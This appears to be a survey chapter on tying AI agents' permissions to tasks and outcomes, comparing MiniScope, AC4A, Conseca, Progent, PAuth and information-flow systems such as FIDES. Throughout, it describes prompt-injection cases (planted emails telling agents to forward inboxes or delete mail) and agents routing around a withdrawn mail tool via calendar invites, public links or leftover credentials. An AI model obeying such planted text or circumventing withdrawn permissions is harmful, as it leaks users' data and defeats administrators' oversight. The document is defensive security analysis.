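According to *Modelling and Enforcing Purpose in Privacy Policies* (2013), most earlier work treated purposes as labels with little or no meaning. A system could check that a request's label matched the data's label, but not whether the action had anything to do with the purpose. *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) fills this gap by defining an action as being for a purpose if and only if it is part of a plan for achieving that purpose as well as possible.

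They describe the situation as a Markov decision process, a standard model of planning under uncertainty. It consists of states, actions, the probability *t*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) that action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s′*, and a reward *r*(*s*, *a*) for taking the action. The reward measures only how well the action serves the purpose. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of taking an action and then continuing in the best possible way is

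*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *t*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) *V*(*s′*),

where the sum runs over all possible next states and *V*(*s′*) is the highest value that the planner can achieve from *s′*. An action passes the test if no other action in that state has a higher value and if its own value is above zero. The second condition excludes pointless extras, such as sending a patient's file to somebody after the diagnosis is complete.

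In their main example, a physician at a hospital also owns a private practice that analyzes X-rays. The hospital lets him send records out only for treatment. An X-ray has a 90% chance of showing the problem clearly. If it does not, he can send it to his practice, whose test finds the problem 80% of the time. A diagnosis is worth 12, and sending the record is worth nothing in itself. With γ set to 0.9 for illustration, the values are as follows:

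- *The X-ray is clear.* Diagnosing immediately is worth 12, and sending the record first is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. Sending it is therefore not for treatment, and the physician has broken the rule.
- *The X-ray is unclear.* Sending the record is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64, and stopping is worth 0. Sending it can be for treatment, even if the test then fails.

An action can be for a purpose without being necessary to achieve it. If a physician could make a diagnosis by either consulting a specialist or ordering an MRI scan, neither would be necessary, but whichever he chose would be for the diagnosis.

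Tschantz and colleagues also tested whether people understand purposes in this way. They asked participants about a hospital worker who shares a patient's record under a policy that allows sharing only for treatment. Of the 187 people whose answers they kept, 95% thought the worker obeyed the policy if the plan was to treat the patient but the treatment failed. If the plan was to save money and the treatment happened to succeed, 71% thought the worker broke it. Most people therefore judged by the plan, not the result. However, the questionnaire described each worker's plan, which may have encouraged participants to think in terms of plans.

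Using the definition requires a model of everything the person or agent could have done, which is hard to build for an office and harder for a command line. The check was also slow, taking 4 to 70 minutes on the test laptop for one record of behavior in a model with about 16,000 states. De Masellis, Ghidini and Ranise (2015), in *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies*, still found existing proposals unsatisfactory because their purposes were ambiguous, they did not support enforcement while a system runs, or both. They proposed writing such policies in a logic that can express conditions on the order of events.

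### A goal as a limit and as a license

The rule "the agent may make a call *only if* it serves the task" uses the goal to limit which calls the agent may make. Without the word "only", the rule permits any call that serves the task. A phrase such as "permission to do what the report requires" could mean either.

Under the planning model, a permission expands to cover new actions when somebody withdraws a resource. Suppose the purpose is to get a report to the sales manager, and mail scores 10, the shared folder 8 and a public link 5. While mail works, it is the best plan, so using the folder or the link does not count as acting for the purpose. When the administrator removes mail, the folder becomes the best plan. If the folder then becomes unavailable too, the best plan is to share the report through a link that anyone can open. Each withdrawal makes the next route permissible, however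 risky it is, because the score depends only on whether the manager gets the report.

Tschantz and colleagues would not have to accept this result. They designed their definition to test whether an action is for a purpose, and a hospital that used it could have other rules as well. The trouble comes from treating "this action is for the purpose" as a sufficient reason to allow it. The argument against doing so has three premises:

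1. A grant limited only by a goal permits every call that serves the goal.
2. For many goals, some of the calls that would serve them also have effects that somebody is entitled to forbid.
3. Those effects do not change whether the call serves the goal.
4. Therefore such a grant permits some calls that somebody is entitled to forbid.

To avoid this, a goal-scoped grant also needs limits on means, which can rule out a call even if it serves the goal.

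One could reject the third premise by writing a better goal, such as "deliver the report without letting customer data leave the company". This works only because the added words are themselves a limit on means. Users write tasks and administrators write company rules, so a limit that appears only in the task is missing whenever a user forgets to include it.

The permission system exists partly for occasions when an agent's judgment fails, as it often did after the errors in Jha and colleagues' experiments. A system that allows whatever serves the task provides no separate check on those occasions. This is a reason to take the first premise literally, even though a well-trained agent may show the same restraint as a sensible assistant, who would not break into a locked office to fetch a file.

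The argument also applies to task-authorized operations. These limit the agent by specifying the means exactly, but a person or system has to choose them by reading the task. If that person or system can choose any route that reaches the goal, it may authorize the public link, giving the agent explicit permission to create it.

The safest arrangement combines both kinds of condition. The system allows *o* only if *o* is in *C*(*k*, *e*) and carrying it out would not cause a forbidden result. Sharma and colleagues separate the two layers in a similar way. If a company caps payments at $500 and a user tells the agent to pay $100, the agent may not pay $499 just because that is under the cap, and a request to pay $9,000 would not lift the cap. In Byun and colleagues' purpose tree, prohibitions likewise override allowed purposes.

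A badly chosen limit on the means an agent may use blocks legitimate work. For example, a rule against putting any customer data in shared documents would prevent the leak to the consultant, but it could also stop the agent from delivering a report that names the company's largest customers.

### Four hard cases

Suppose the user asks the agent to "send the sales figures to everyone who needs them". Nobody can list the authorized operations until somebody decides who needs the figures. Sharma and colleagues set ambiguity aside as a separate problem. They point out that even when a task is clear, such as transferring exactly $100 to Bob, today's services grant permission to transfer any amount to anyone. That is a good reason to study ambiguity and overly broad permissions separately, but a precise authorization still needs a precise task. They suggest that the agent state how it understands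 the request and let the user confirm it. The office agent could name three recipients and wait for the user to approve them. In the meantime, the outcome rule protects the data because it applies no matter who the recipients are.

A task can also have two purposes. Suppose the user wants the agent to use the customer records both to write the sales report and to choose targets for an advertising campaign, but the customers have agreed only to the first use. Reading the records once serves both purposes. In an earlier report, *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011), Tschantz, Datta and Wing acknowledged that one plan can include actions for different purposes and that this complicates their definition. For rules that prohibit a purpose, they advised that, in practice, auditors investigate only behavior that no allowed purpose would explain. An auditor who followed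 this advice would not investigate the agent's read, because the sales report explains it.

Here, though, both purposes are clear from the request, so the system can refuse the campaign and allow the report. It should also give any later campaign work to an agent that has never received the records, since the first agent still has them in its conversation.

An agent may need to pursue sub-goals that the user never mentioned. To add up sales from several countries, it may have to look up exchange rates, and few users would object. On the planning definition, the lookup is for the report because the best plan includes it. But if the agent can deliver the report only by mail, the best plan may also include getting the mail permission back, so being part of the plan cannot be enough to authorize a sub-goal. A better rule is that every sub-goal inherits the limits of the main task, and that the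 agent needs fresh approval for any sub-goal that would give it a new permission. Under this rule, the agent could look up exchange rates without asking, but would need approval to obtain a new mail token. The rule would sometimes delay harmless work, such as when the agent needs access to another department's spreadsheet.

The hardest case for task-scoped permissions is an action that serves the task but harms somebody outside it. Suppose the report has to compare the company's prices with those of a small online shop. The agent downloads every page of the shop's site at once, which makes the site too slow for its customers. The download serves the task and reveals no customer data. As with Comet in Amazon's store, the user cannot consent on the site's behalf, so somebody has to add a limit to protect the shop, such as a maximum number of requests per minute, or the shop has to enforce one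 itself.

### Whether anyone can observe a purpose

A common objection to purpose-based rules is that an observer sees what someone does but not why. When the X-ray is unclear, a physician will send the record whether he wants only to treat the patient or only to earn money for his practice. Tschantz and colleagues call this "tenable deniability" and consider it practically impossible to prove that somebody acted only for an allowed purpose.

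Tschantz, Datta and Wing reply that an auditor can still prove some violations. The physician broke the rule if nobody planning for treatment would have done what the log shows, such as sending out a clear X-ray. If the log is consistent with treatment, he is at least doing the right things, even if for the wrong reasons. For an AI agent this is often good enough, because a leak does the same damage whatever caused the agent to make the call. It is less reassuring when the agent reads records for a permitted report and later uses what it learned for something else. Their later paper, *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, extends the planning model to cover the use of information.

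Jafari and colleagues reply that the workflow reveals the purpose, so nobody has to guess at motives. This works in a hospital with fixed procedures, but an agent that makes up its own steps has no such workflow. They also warn that a workflow that stops halfway can no longer be assumed to serve its purpose. The office agent's work can stop halfway if it reads the customer records and then loses the means to deliver its report.

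Noyan argues that agents are easier to supervise than people in this respect because their tasks arrive as machine-readable text. A system can compare each permission with a written request, which it could seldom do for an employee. But the text shows only what somebody asked for, not why the agent later makes a particular call. The text also may not come from the user, and Noyan acknowledges that an attacker who can alter the task description can get the classifier to grant too much.

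The objection is weaker against rules that do not depend on motives. A system enforces task-authorized operations by comparing each call with the stated task, and it enforces an outcome rule by checking only what the call would do. If the office agent tries to put customer records in an invitation to an outside guest, a system enforcing the outcome rule refuses the call whether the agent was trying to meet its deadline or following an attacker's instructions.

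## Permissions computed from the task

To tie permissions to a task, the system must work out what the task needs each time it receives a request. Designs published since 2025 start from different information, such as the agent's plan, the text of the request or the user's own choices. They also differ in whether a person, a fixed procedure or a language model sets the limits. Most give the agent a set of grants or rules to stay within, while a system called PAuth authorizes individual operations.

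### The smallest grant for a plan

Services such as Gmail already divide their functions into scopes, so an agent could ask for only the scopes that its task requires. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) built MiniScope, a system that selects these scopes. The agent first submits a plan listing the calls it intends to make. MiniScope finds the least permissive set of scopes that covers the plan and asks the user to approve any that the agent does not already hold. It then checks each call against the approved scopes. The user's credentials stay inside MiniScope, so the agent never sees them.

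MiniScope ranks scopes by breadth, using the services' public documentation. One scope ranks below another if the functions it permits are a subset of those the other permits. Scope names are a poor guide to this ranking. In Google Calendar, "events.readonly" sounds broader than "events.public.readonly", but it permits fewer functions.

To choose the scopes, let *x*ᵥ be 1 if the user is to grant scope *v* and 0 if not. The cost of a scope is the number of functions it permits. MiniScope then solves this problem:

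minimize Σ cost(*v*) *x*ᵥ, so that at least one chosen scope permits each call in the plan.

This is the same kind of hitting-set problem as in the office, except that the solution is a set of permissions to grant rather than remove. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately would not always work, because several scopes can permit the same function, as they do for 24 of Google Calendar's 37 functions. Suppose a plan has two calls. The narrowest scope for the first permits three functions and the narrowest for the second permits four, while another scope permits five functions, including the two that the plan calls. The function counts of the two separate scopes add up to seven, compared with five for the shared scope.

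Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on requests that a language model invented for ten real services. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the running time. They also had language models from 2025 choose the scopes, and the best of these models found the least permissive set only 70% to 83% of the time. When they applied their method to connectors that ChatGPT and Claude offer for outside services, they found six that requested more than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested scopes that permit 50 functions when 32 would have been enough. The extra functions included changing and deleting emails, although the connector was advertised only for reading them.

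MiniScope grants the least permission that the agent's plan requires, but the plan may include more than the task needs. In one example, a user asks the agent to reply to an email, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterward. The agent adds the deletion to its plan. The smallest scope that permits deletion is full access to Gmail, so MiniScope asks the user to approve that, and the user can refuse. The protection depends on the user noticing that a reply should not require full access. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope needed confirmation for 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was.

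MiniScope also doesn't check arguments. If the user approves a scope for sending mail, the agent can send anything to anyone. Zhu and colleagues chose this coarse level because they expect users who have to approve every detail to start approving without reading.

### One permission for two routes

An agent may be able to reach a calendar through both an API and a web page. An administrator who sets permissions by tool has to block each route separately. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to the resource instead. Each permission combines a resource with an action, such as reading the calendar for June 2026, and applies however the agent reaches the calendar.

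The user creates these permissions on a dashboard, or describes them in ordinary language and reviews a language model's draft. For API calls, the application's developer supplies a function that identifies the resources each call needs. AC4A subtracts the granted resources from the needed ones and allows the call only if nothing remains. For example, if the agent asks for June and July but has permission only for June, July remains, so AC4A refuses the call. For web pages, a configuration file links parts of the page to resources. Before the agent sees the page, AC4A hides any part that the agent isn't permitted to use.

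Sharma and Grossman demonstrated this with an agent that booked a flight using Outlook's calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. With permission to read the calendar for June, the agent could see June but could not see July or create an event in June. The result was the same through the programming interface and the browser, so one grant covered both routes, at least in these case studies. They did not measure how often the system makes mistakes or blocks ordinary work.

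AC4A's weak point is how it maps calls and page elements to resources. If a developer's function lists only January for a call that also reads February, AC4A enforces the wrong limit. On web pages, unmapped elements need no permission and stay visible, which reverses default deny. Sharma and Grossman consider this practical because most elements are headings, logos and menus. But if a calendar site adds a new button for sharing, an agent can use it until somebody maps it. Sharma and Grossman regard writing and maintaining these mappings as AC4A's most significant practical limitation.

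### Permissions predicted from the request

In Noyan's design, a small language model reads the task description and predicts which of 15 permissions the task needs. The agent receives a permission only if the model predicts it, the user's department may hold it, and no rule forbids combining it with another. The agent lacks credentials for any other permission. The design does not check individual calls, so the agent can use its permissions with any arguments.

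Noyan trained the model on 500 invented office tasks and tested it on 100 more. Each of the 15 permissions had a weight from 1 to 3 according to its risk, for a total of 31. Limiting permissions by department removed 27.9% of this total on average, and adding the model's predictions raised the figure to 84.4%. These percentages include needed permissions that were removed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. Of the 100 test tasks, 23 lost at least one permission they needed.

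Before the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for practical use. Fewer than 10% of tasks should lose a needed permission, and the average precision of the predictions should be at least 0.90. No version met both. At the same settings, Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, left 11% of tasks without a needed permission, compared with 21% for the small model, but it gave an unnecessary permission to 42% of tasks, compared with 23%. All the tasks were legitimate, so the study measured what a hijacked agent could have used, not how often an attack would succeed.

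The combination rules address leaks like the one in the office example, where each permission looks harmless alone. One rule removes web requests from an agent that can also read the database. The rules made no difference when the model's predictions were already applied. When only department limits applied, the rules reduced the weighted permissions of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

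Most of this blocking was unnecessary. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 needed only one of the two permissions in the forbidden pair, but the department held both. Noyan suggests applying the rule while the agent works, so that it loses the second permission only after using the first. The office agent could then make web requests until it read the customer records. This version still needs testing.

### Rules that a model writes

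A permission to send external email does not limit who receives it or what it contains. Rules about a tool call's arguments can limit both, but nobody has time to write new ones for every request. Two systems, Conseca and Progent, have a language model write the rules and use ordinary code to enforce them.

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, which uses a model to write the rules for each task. The model receives the user's request, the tool documentation and information the developer trusts, such as the user's address book and file names. It writes a rule for each function, with a reason in plain language. For example, when Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails, the rules let it send mail only as Alice, only to work addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject line, and they forbid it to delete anything. The model does not read the emails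 before writing the rules, because an outsider could have put instructions in them.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 tasks they wrote for an agent with access to files and email. The table shows the average number of tasks the agent completed over five trials.

| Policy | Tasks completed, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 14.0 |
| Fixed rules that forbid only deletion | 12.2 |
| Rules written by Conseca | 12.0 |
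| Fixed rules that forbid every change | 0.0 |

The test also included a planted email telling the agent to forward messages about security problems. Without a policy, the agent obeyed even when the user had only asked it to sort the mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to do what urgent emails requested. These results suggest that task-specific rules can stop some attacks without blocking most work, but 20 tasks are too few to estimate how often the rules would be wrong.

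Open-ended requests are harder for this design to handle. If Alice asks the agent to carry out the tasks in her manager's email, nobody can list the necessary calls until somebody reads it. Conseca's policy writer cannot read the email without exposing itself to an attack. Tsai and Bagdasarian describe this as a fundamental limitation, which a developer could ease by asking the user for more information or by removing possible instructions from the email before the policy writer reads it.

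Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, instead let the rules change during the task. A rule allows or forbids a tool when its arguments meet certain conditions, and the system blocks any call that no rule covers. Their main example starts with a user who asks the agent to do what Alice's weekly to-do email says:

1. A language model writes a policy that allows the agent only to search for that email.
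2. The email asks the agent to summarize the user's recent emails and post the summary on Slack, a chat service. The model proposes three more tools, and because this expands the policy, somebody has to approve it.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, "alice". The model proposes limiting Slack messages to that name, which takes effect automatically because it only narrows the policy.
4. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. If this deceives the model into proposing a rule that allows the forwarding, the proposal is an expansion and needs approval.

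Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P′* takes effect without approval only if

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

Progent checks this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. The solver looks for a call that *P′* allows and *P* does not. If there is none, the change is safe in the sense that it allows the agent no new calls. The set of allowed calls therefore cannot grow between approvals.

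On AgentDojo, a test of whether planted text can hijack agents during everyday tasks, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, a similar test, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agents remained about as useful as before. In AgentDojo, only 6% of policy updates needed approval.

The main tests assumed a careless user who approved every expansion, so the approval step cannot explain the low attack rates. The rules themselves seem to have stopped most attacks. The initial policy alone, which the model wrote before the agent read anything hostile, reduced the attack rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%.

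### When a model writes the policy that binds it

This arrangement is somewhat circular. A system checks an agent's calls because language models make mistakes, but if a language model writes the policy, the system may enforce a mistake in it. Zhu and colleagues object to such designs for this reason. Telling a model to follow least privilege does not guarantee that it will. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that hostile text in a tool's results could lead Progent's updates to relax its limits. This criticism appears to concern an earlier version, since the current one sends every expansion for approval, but it still applies if someone sets the system to approve expansions automatically.

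One reply is that the policy writer and the agent receive different information. Conseca's writer receives only trusted information, and Progent's writer receives only the request and the list of tools when creating the initial policy. An attacker who controls an email can then deceive the agent without changing that policy. This is a good reply to concerns about attacks, provided that the trusted information deserves trust. Conseca's prototype trusts file names, for instance, but an outsider may have named a file that the user saved from an email.

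Separating the inputs does not prevent an honest misunderstanding. Suppose a user asks the office agent to tidy the customer database, meaning to correct the formatting. If the agent and the policy writer both take this to include deleting inactive customers, the policy will allow the deletions.

The remaining protection depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. If each misunderstands 5% of requests in this way and their mistakes are independent, both do so in 0.25% of cases (0.05 × 0.05). If they always make the same mistakes, the rate stays at 5% and the policy gives no protection against them. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o for both roles in their main tests, but those tests measured attacks, not how often the two roles shared a misunderstanding.

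MiniScope only partly avoids the circle. A mathematical procedure chooses the scopes, but the agent supplies the plan, so a mistaken plan can still lead to a mistaken grant. Human review breaks the circle if the reviewer reads carefully. Conseca and Progent can show the policy to a person before the task begins, but someone who reviews dozens of policies a day will probably start to skim them.

A more dependable remedy is to set limits that override the model's policy and that no model can change. Progent lets a company write general rules for every task, and a task's own policy cannot allow what these rules forbid. If a general rule forbids deleting customer records, the agent cannot delete them even if a model misunderstands a request to tidy the database. The circularity then matters only for calls that the general rules do not cover, so a company can rely on a model's policy more safely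 if it has already forbidden the most harmful calls.

### Authorizing one exact payment

PAuth, the system that Sharma and colleagues built, goes further than rules about arguments. Each server that provides a tool works out for itself which call the task implies. Suppose a user asks an agent to "pay a quarter of my Citi balance" from an account at another bank, Chase:

1. The user signs the text of the task, so the agent cannot alter it. Both banks receive the text and a description of the available tools.
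2. A language model at each bank translates the task into a short program in a restricted language. The model cannot read emails or web pages, so nobody can plant instructions there to influence the translation. The bank analyzes this program but never runs it.
3. Ordinary code extracts the part of the program that determines a particular call, called a slice. Chase's slice expects a transfer from the user to Citi, with an amount equal to the Citi balance divided by four.
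4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $400 in an envelope, a signed record that contains the number and shows which query produced it.
5. The agent asks Chase to pay Citi $100 and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies Citi's signature, calculates 400 ÷ 4 = 100, and compares the amount and the recipient with its slice.
6. The call matches, so Chase makes the payment. If the agent had asked to pay $101, or to pay somebody else $100, Chase would have asked the user about that specific payment.

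Without the envelope, a compromised agent could claim the balance was $4,000 and pay $1,000. The disadvantage is that Chase learns the user's Citi balance and reads the whole task. Sharma and colleagues consider this unavoidable, since a server cannot check whether a call fits a task it has not seen.

A slice can also fix a value that the user never stated. In another of the paper's examples, the user asks the agent to refund $10 that a friend has just sent. The slice requires the recipient to be someone who sent the user $10, according to the bank's signed records, so the agent cannot choose who gets the money.

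PAuth is less exposed to the circularity objection because an error in the translation usually produces a slice that the right call fails to match, so the user gets an unnecessary question. A wrong call passes only if it exactly matches the mistaken slice, which Sharma and colleagues consider extremely unlikely because so many amounts and recipients are possible. Their argument is convincing for an attacker's calls, which are unrelated to the mistake, but less so when the server's model and the agent misread an ambiguous task in the same way, because their errors would then match.

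Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on their own benchmark of 100 legitimate tasks and 634 adversarial calls. The adversarial calls changed an amount or a recipient, used a tool the task did not need, or skipped a condition such as a spending limit.

| Wording of the tasks | Tasks completed without a question | Adversarial calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71 of 100 | 634 of 634 |
| Rewritten with every detail | 100 of 100 | 634 of 634 |

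"Blocked" here means the server asked the user, so the outcome would still depend on the user's answer. The perfect score for legitimate tasks also depends on how the tasks were rewritten. One original task asks the agent to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels", and the rewritten version names the channels. Even if everyday requests were as precise as the rewritten ones, 100 successes in 100 tasks would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3% at 95% confidence.

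PAuth asks the user when a task is ambiguous, as it did for 29 of the original tasks. When a value depends on something the server cannot determine from the task, such as the third address in the user's contacts file, the server puts a placeholder that no value can match in the slice, so the call goes to the user. The agent can avoid this by looking up the address beforehand and showing the user a rewritten task, with the address highlighted, to confirm and sign.

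Open-ended tasks can work similarly, but they need more steps. If the user asks the agent to do what the manager's email says, the agent has to read the email, write out the resulting tasks and ask the user to sign them. Sharma and colleagues suggest that agents plan further ahead so that one signature covers more calls. In their benchmark, 26 of the 100 tasks needed at least five calls, and one approval of the text replaced a separate approval for each call. But a longer task gives the user more to read, and PAuth relies on the user reviewing the text carefully.

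### Permissions left over from other tasks

Even a perfect calculation of the permissions for one task does not remove those the agent kept from earlier tasks. In MiniScope, the user can approve a scope once, for the current session, or permanently. Temporary approvals expire, but permanent ones carry over into the calculation for each new task. A user who often chooses "Always allow" therefore gives the agent a growing set of permissions, most of which are unnecessary for any particular task.

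AC4A's permissions last until somebody removes them. Sharma and Grossman describe a user who lets the agent write to a calendar date so that it can change one event. The agent could later use the same permission to delete another event on that date. Overlapping permissions make access harder to remove. If the user has granted access to both October 2026 and all of 2026, removing the October permission leaves October accessible.

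The other designs tie permissions more closely to the task. Conseca writes a new policy for each request, and Progent does the same except for its general rules. PAuth authorizes only the calls that the signed task implies. Noyan proposes starting a new agent for each task, giving it only that task's credentials, and shutting it down afterward. This would also remove customer records from the agent's conversation, as long as the next agent did not inherit it.

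A script can also bypass the check by using a leftover credential, such as a mail token saved during an earlier job, to contact the mail service directly. Progent could restrict commands by their text, but the text "run report.py" does not show what the script does. It is safer to store credentials where the agent cannot read them, as MiniScope does, or to check the call at the service, as PAuth does.

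### When the planned tool is withdrawn

Suppose the office agent is working on the task "get the sales report to the sales manager" when the administrator removes the mail sender, and the agent then tries to send the report in a calendar invitation. None of these studies withdrew a tool that the agent had planned to use, so the last column of the table shows what would probably happen, inferred from each design.

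| Design | Who or what sets the limits | What the system checks | What happens to the invitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniScope | A calculation based on the agent's plan, with the user's approval | Whether an approved scope permits the function | It passes if the agent already holds a suitable scope. Otherwise, the user gets a question. |
| AC4A | The user | Whether the granted resources cover the needed ones | It passes if the agent may create events on that date. Otherwise, AC4A refuses it. |
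| Noyan's design | A small model that reads the task | Whether the agent holds the credential | It passes if the agent received calendar access for this task. Otherwise, the agent cannot send it. |
| Conseca | A language model that sees trusted information | The function and its arguments | Conseca refuses it unless the existing policy allows it. |
| Progent | A language model, with approval for expansions | The tool and its arguments | Progent refuses it unless a rule allows it. A new rule would need approval. |
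| PAuth | A language model at each server | The exact call and the origin of its values | The user gets a question unless the server's slice already expects an invitation. |

PAuth has the closest evidence on this point. Some of its 634 adversarial calls used a tool the task did not need, and all of those led to a question. But the planned tool still worked in those tests.

The timing of the withdrawal may matter more than the choice of design. A policy computed before the withdrawal is based on a plan to send mail, so it usually doesn't cover a substitute. If the system computes permissions again after the withdrawal, it may grant the substitute, as task-selected grants can. In Progent, for example, the policy for next week's report could reasonably include the calendar because mail is no longer in the list of tools. By default, Progent doesn't require anyone to approve the initial policy.

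Conseca could allow the calendar in the same way, because it also uses the documentation of the available tools to write a new policy for each request. In PAuth, the outcome again depends on whether the user specifically asks for mail. Noyan's classifier is less likely to make this substitution, because it receives only the task description and no information about which tools still work.

Circularity is therefore a problem here even without an attack or a misunderstanding. The policy writer has no basis for treating the calendar differently from any other tool unless somebody gives it the reason the calendar was withdrawn.

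The effect also depends on what the administrator removes. In MiniScope, removing one scope may not stop a function that another scope also permits. For example, either of two scopes lets an agent read basic information about a Google calendar. In AC4A, removing a permission for a resource blocks access to it through both the programming interface and the web page, to the extent that the mappings are complete. If the administrator switches off the programming interface but leaves the permission in place, the agent can still use the page.

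After blocking a call, Progent by default gives the agent a reason and the instruction "Please try other tools or arguments and continue to finish the user task". This is useful when an attack has distracted the agent from a legitimate task, the situation Shi and colleagues designed it for. After a deliberate withdrawal, the same instruction encourages the agent to look for a substitute. Conseca's prototype also lets the agent propose another action, and stops after ten failures in a row. AC4A offers several settings, from asking the user to granting the missing permission automatically.

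Even a request for approval may go to the wrong person. Surapani and colleagues treat the user and the organization that runs the agent as separate sources of authority, and note that a user may request something the organization prohibits. In the office example, the user who wants the report delivered may not have heard about the suspected leak, and so will probably agree if MiniScope or PAuth prompts them to approve an invitation. The prompt protects the customer data only if it goes to the administrator, or if the user learns why mail is unavailable.

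The administrator could instead turn the withdrawal into a general rule in Progent, such as one that forbids invitations to outside guests. The rule would apply to every later task, whatever policy the model wrote or the user approved. However, Progent's rules refer to particular tools and their arguments, so the administrator would need separate rules for invitations, shared links and commands that upload files. The model's policy for the next report could still allow any route these rules missed.

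## Restrictions on effects, whichever tool is used

An outcome rule such as "customer data must not reach anyone outside the company" covers every route, so the administrator does not need a separate rule for each tool. To enforce it, a system has to check something every route has in common. In each of the office agent's four routes, data leaves the agent's environment and somebody new can read it. The system can therefore control what crosses the environment's boundary, or track the data and check who would receive it.

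### Confinement

Confinement limits what a program and everything it starts can reach. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Lampson described a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure the program doesn't pass the data to anyone else. He also pointed out that a program could leak data through covert channels, such as its effect on the computer's workload.

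Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, built a confined environment for Boundary-Bench, their test of coding agents. Its strictest version has three kinds of limit:

- *Network.* All traffic goes through a proxy, an intermediary program that the agent cannot reconfigure. The proxy forwards requests to a list of 205 domains, plus the one that serves the agent's own model, and rejects everything else.
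- *Files.* The agent can write only to its workspace and a few temporary and cache folders.
- *Privileges.* The agent runs as an ordinary user and cannot become an administrator.

The operating system enforces these limits on every process the agent starts. If the office agent's command line ran in this environment, an upload to an unlisted server would fail whether the agent used a standard command or wrote its own program. The administrator would not need to list the programs the command line can run.

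Confinement works less well for the calendar. The agent needs the company's calendar service, so that service's domain has to be on the list of allowed domains. Invitations to outsiders and colleagues go to that same domain, so the proxy allows both. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) similarly notes that if a confined agent is allowed to send mail, a planted instruction can still get sensitive data out in a plausible message. Confinement doesn't cover tools that a supplier runs on its own servers, such as Anthropic's web search.

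### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data, updates the labels when data is combined, and checks them before data leaves. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) contrasts this with access control, which determines whether an agent may use a tool but not where information goes afterward. *SPA* (2026) describes two branches of the older theory: the Bell–LaPadula model, which protects confidentiality by keeping sensitive data from unauthorized destinations, and the Biba model, which protects integrity by keeping untrusted data from influencing actions that need trustworthy inputs.

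Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, applied both ideas to agents in a system called FIDES. For confidentiality, a label can be the set of people who may read the data. Let *S*(*x*) be that set for data *x*. Anything derived from both *x* and *y* is open only to people who may read both:

*S*(*xy*) = *S*(*x*) ∩ *S*(*y*).

Let *R* be the set of people who could read whatever an operation sends. The system allows the operation only if every one of them may read the data:

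*R* ⊆ *S*(*x*).

In the office, a labeled flow would work as follows:

1. The agent reads the customer records, which carry the label {user, sales manager, finance director}.
2. It reads the price list, which every employee may see, and writes a report from both sources. The harness intersects the two labels, so the report's readers are the user, the sales manager and the finance director.
3. The agent tries to put the report in an invitation to an outside guest. The harness finds that *R* is {user, guest}.
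4. The guest is not in the report's label, so the harness refuses the call.

The same comparison settles the agent's other options.

| What the agent tries to do with the report | Who could read it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Mail it to the sales manager | Sales manager | Allow |
| Mail it to an outsider | The outsider | Refuse |
| Put it in an invitation to the sales manager | User, sales manager | Allow |
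| Create a link that anyone can open | Anyone | Refuse |
| Paste it into a document that an outside consultant can open | User, consultant | Refuse |
| Save it in the sales manager's folder | User, sales manager | Allow |

With this check in place, the administrator could restore the agent's access to the mail sender. The agent could then email the sales manager again, but the check would block mail to an outsider, just as it would block the invitation and the link.

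The rule is the same for every tool, but the harness has to work out *R* for each one. For mail, *R* is the list of recipients. For a command with network access, the harness may be unable to determine who will receive the output, so a cautious system treats everyone as a possible recipient. Facts needed to determine *R* may also be missing from the agent's conversation. For example, the agent can see a document's name without seeing that a consultant can open it. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) proposes keeping a separate model of the organization's people, files and rules, and simulating each call on that model before running it.

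CaMeL, another system from 2025, records the sources and permitted readers of every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), one language model turns the user's request into a plan in restricted Python, and a second model extracts information from untrusted data. An interpreter carries out the plan and checks each tool call against the recorded sources and permitted readers of its arguments. Because the second model cannot send instructions to the first, a planted email cannot change the plan.

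### Working after reading confidential data

A label can spread too far because nobody can tell exactly which parts of its input a language model used to write a sentence. A simple system therefore gives everything the model writes the labels of everything it has read. Under such a system, the office agent could not email a restaurant to book a table after reading the customer records.

FIDES reduces this problem by storing restricted data in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. The agent can then place the records in the sales manager's folder without reading them, and its later messages carry no extra restriction. If it needs a fact from the data, it can ask an isolated model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. The label on a yes-or-no answer records that it carries at most one bit of information. A policy can allow the agent to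 release or act on such an answer while forbidding both for free text.

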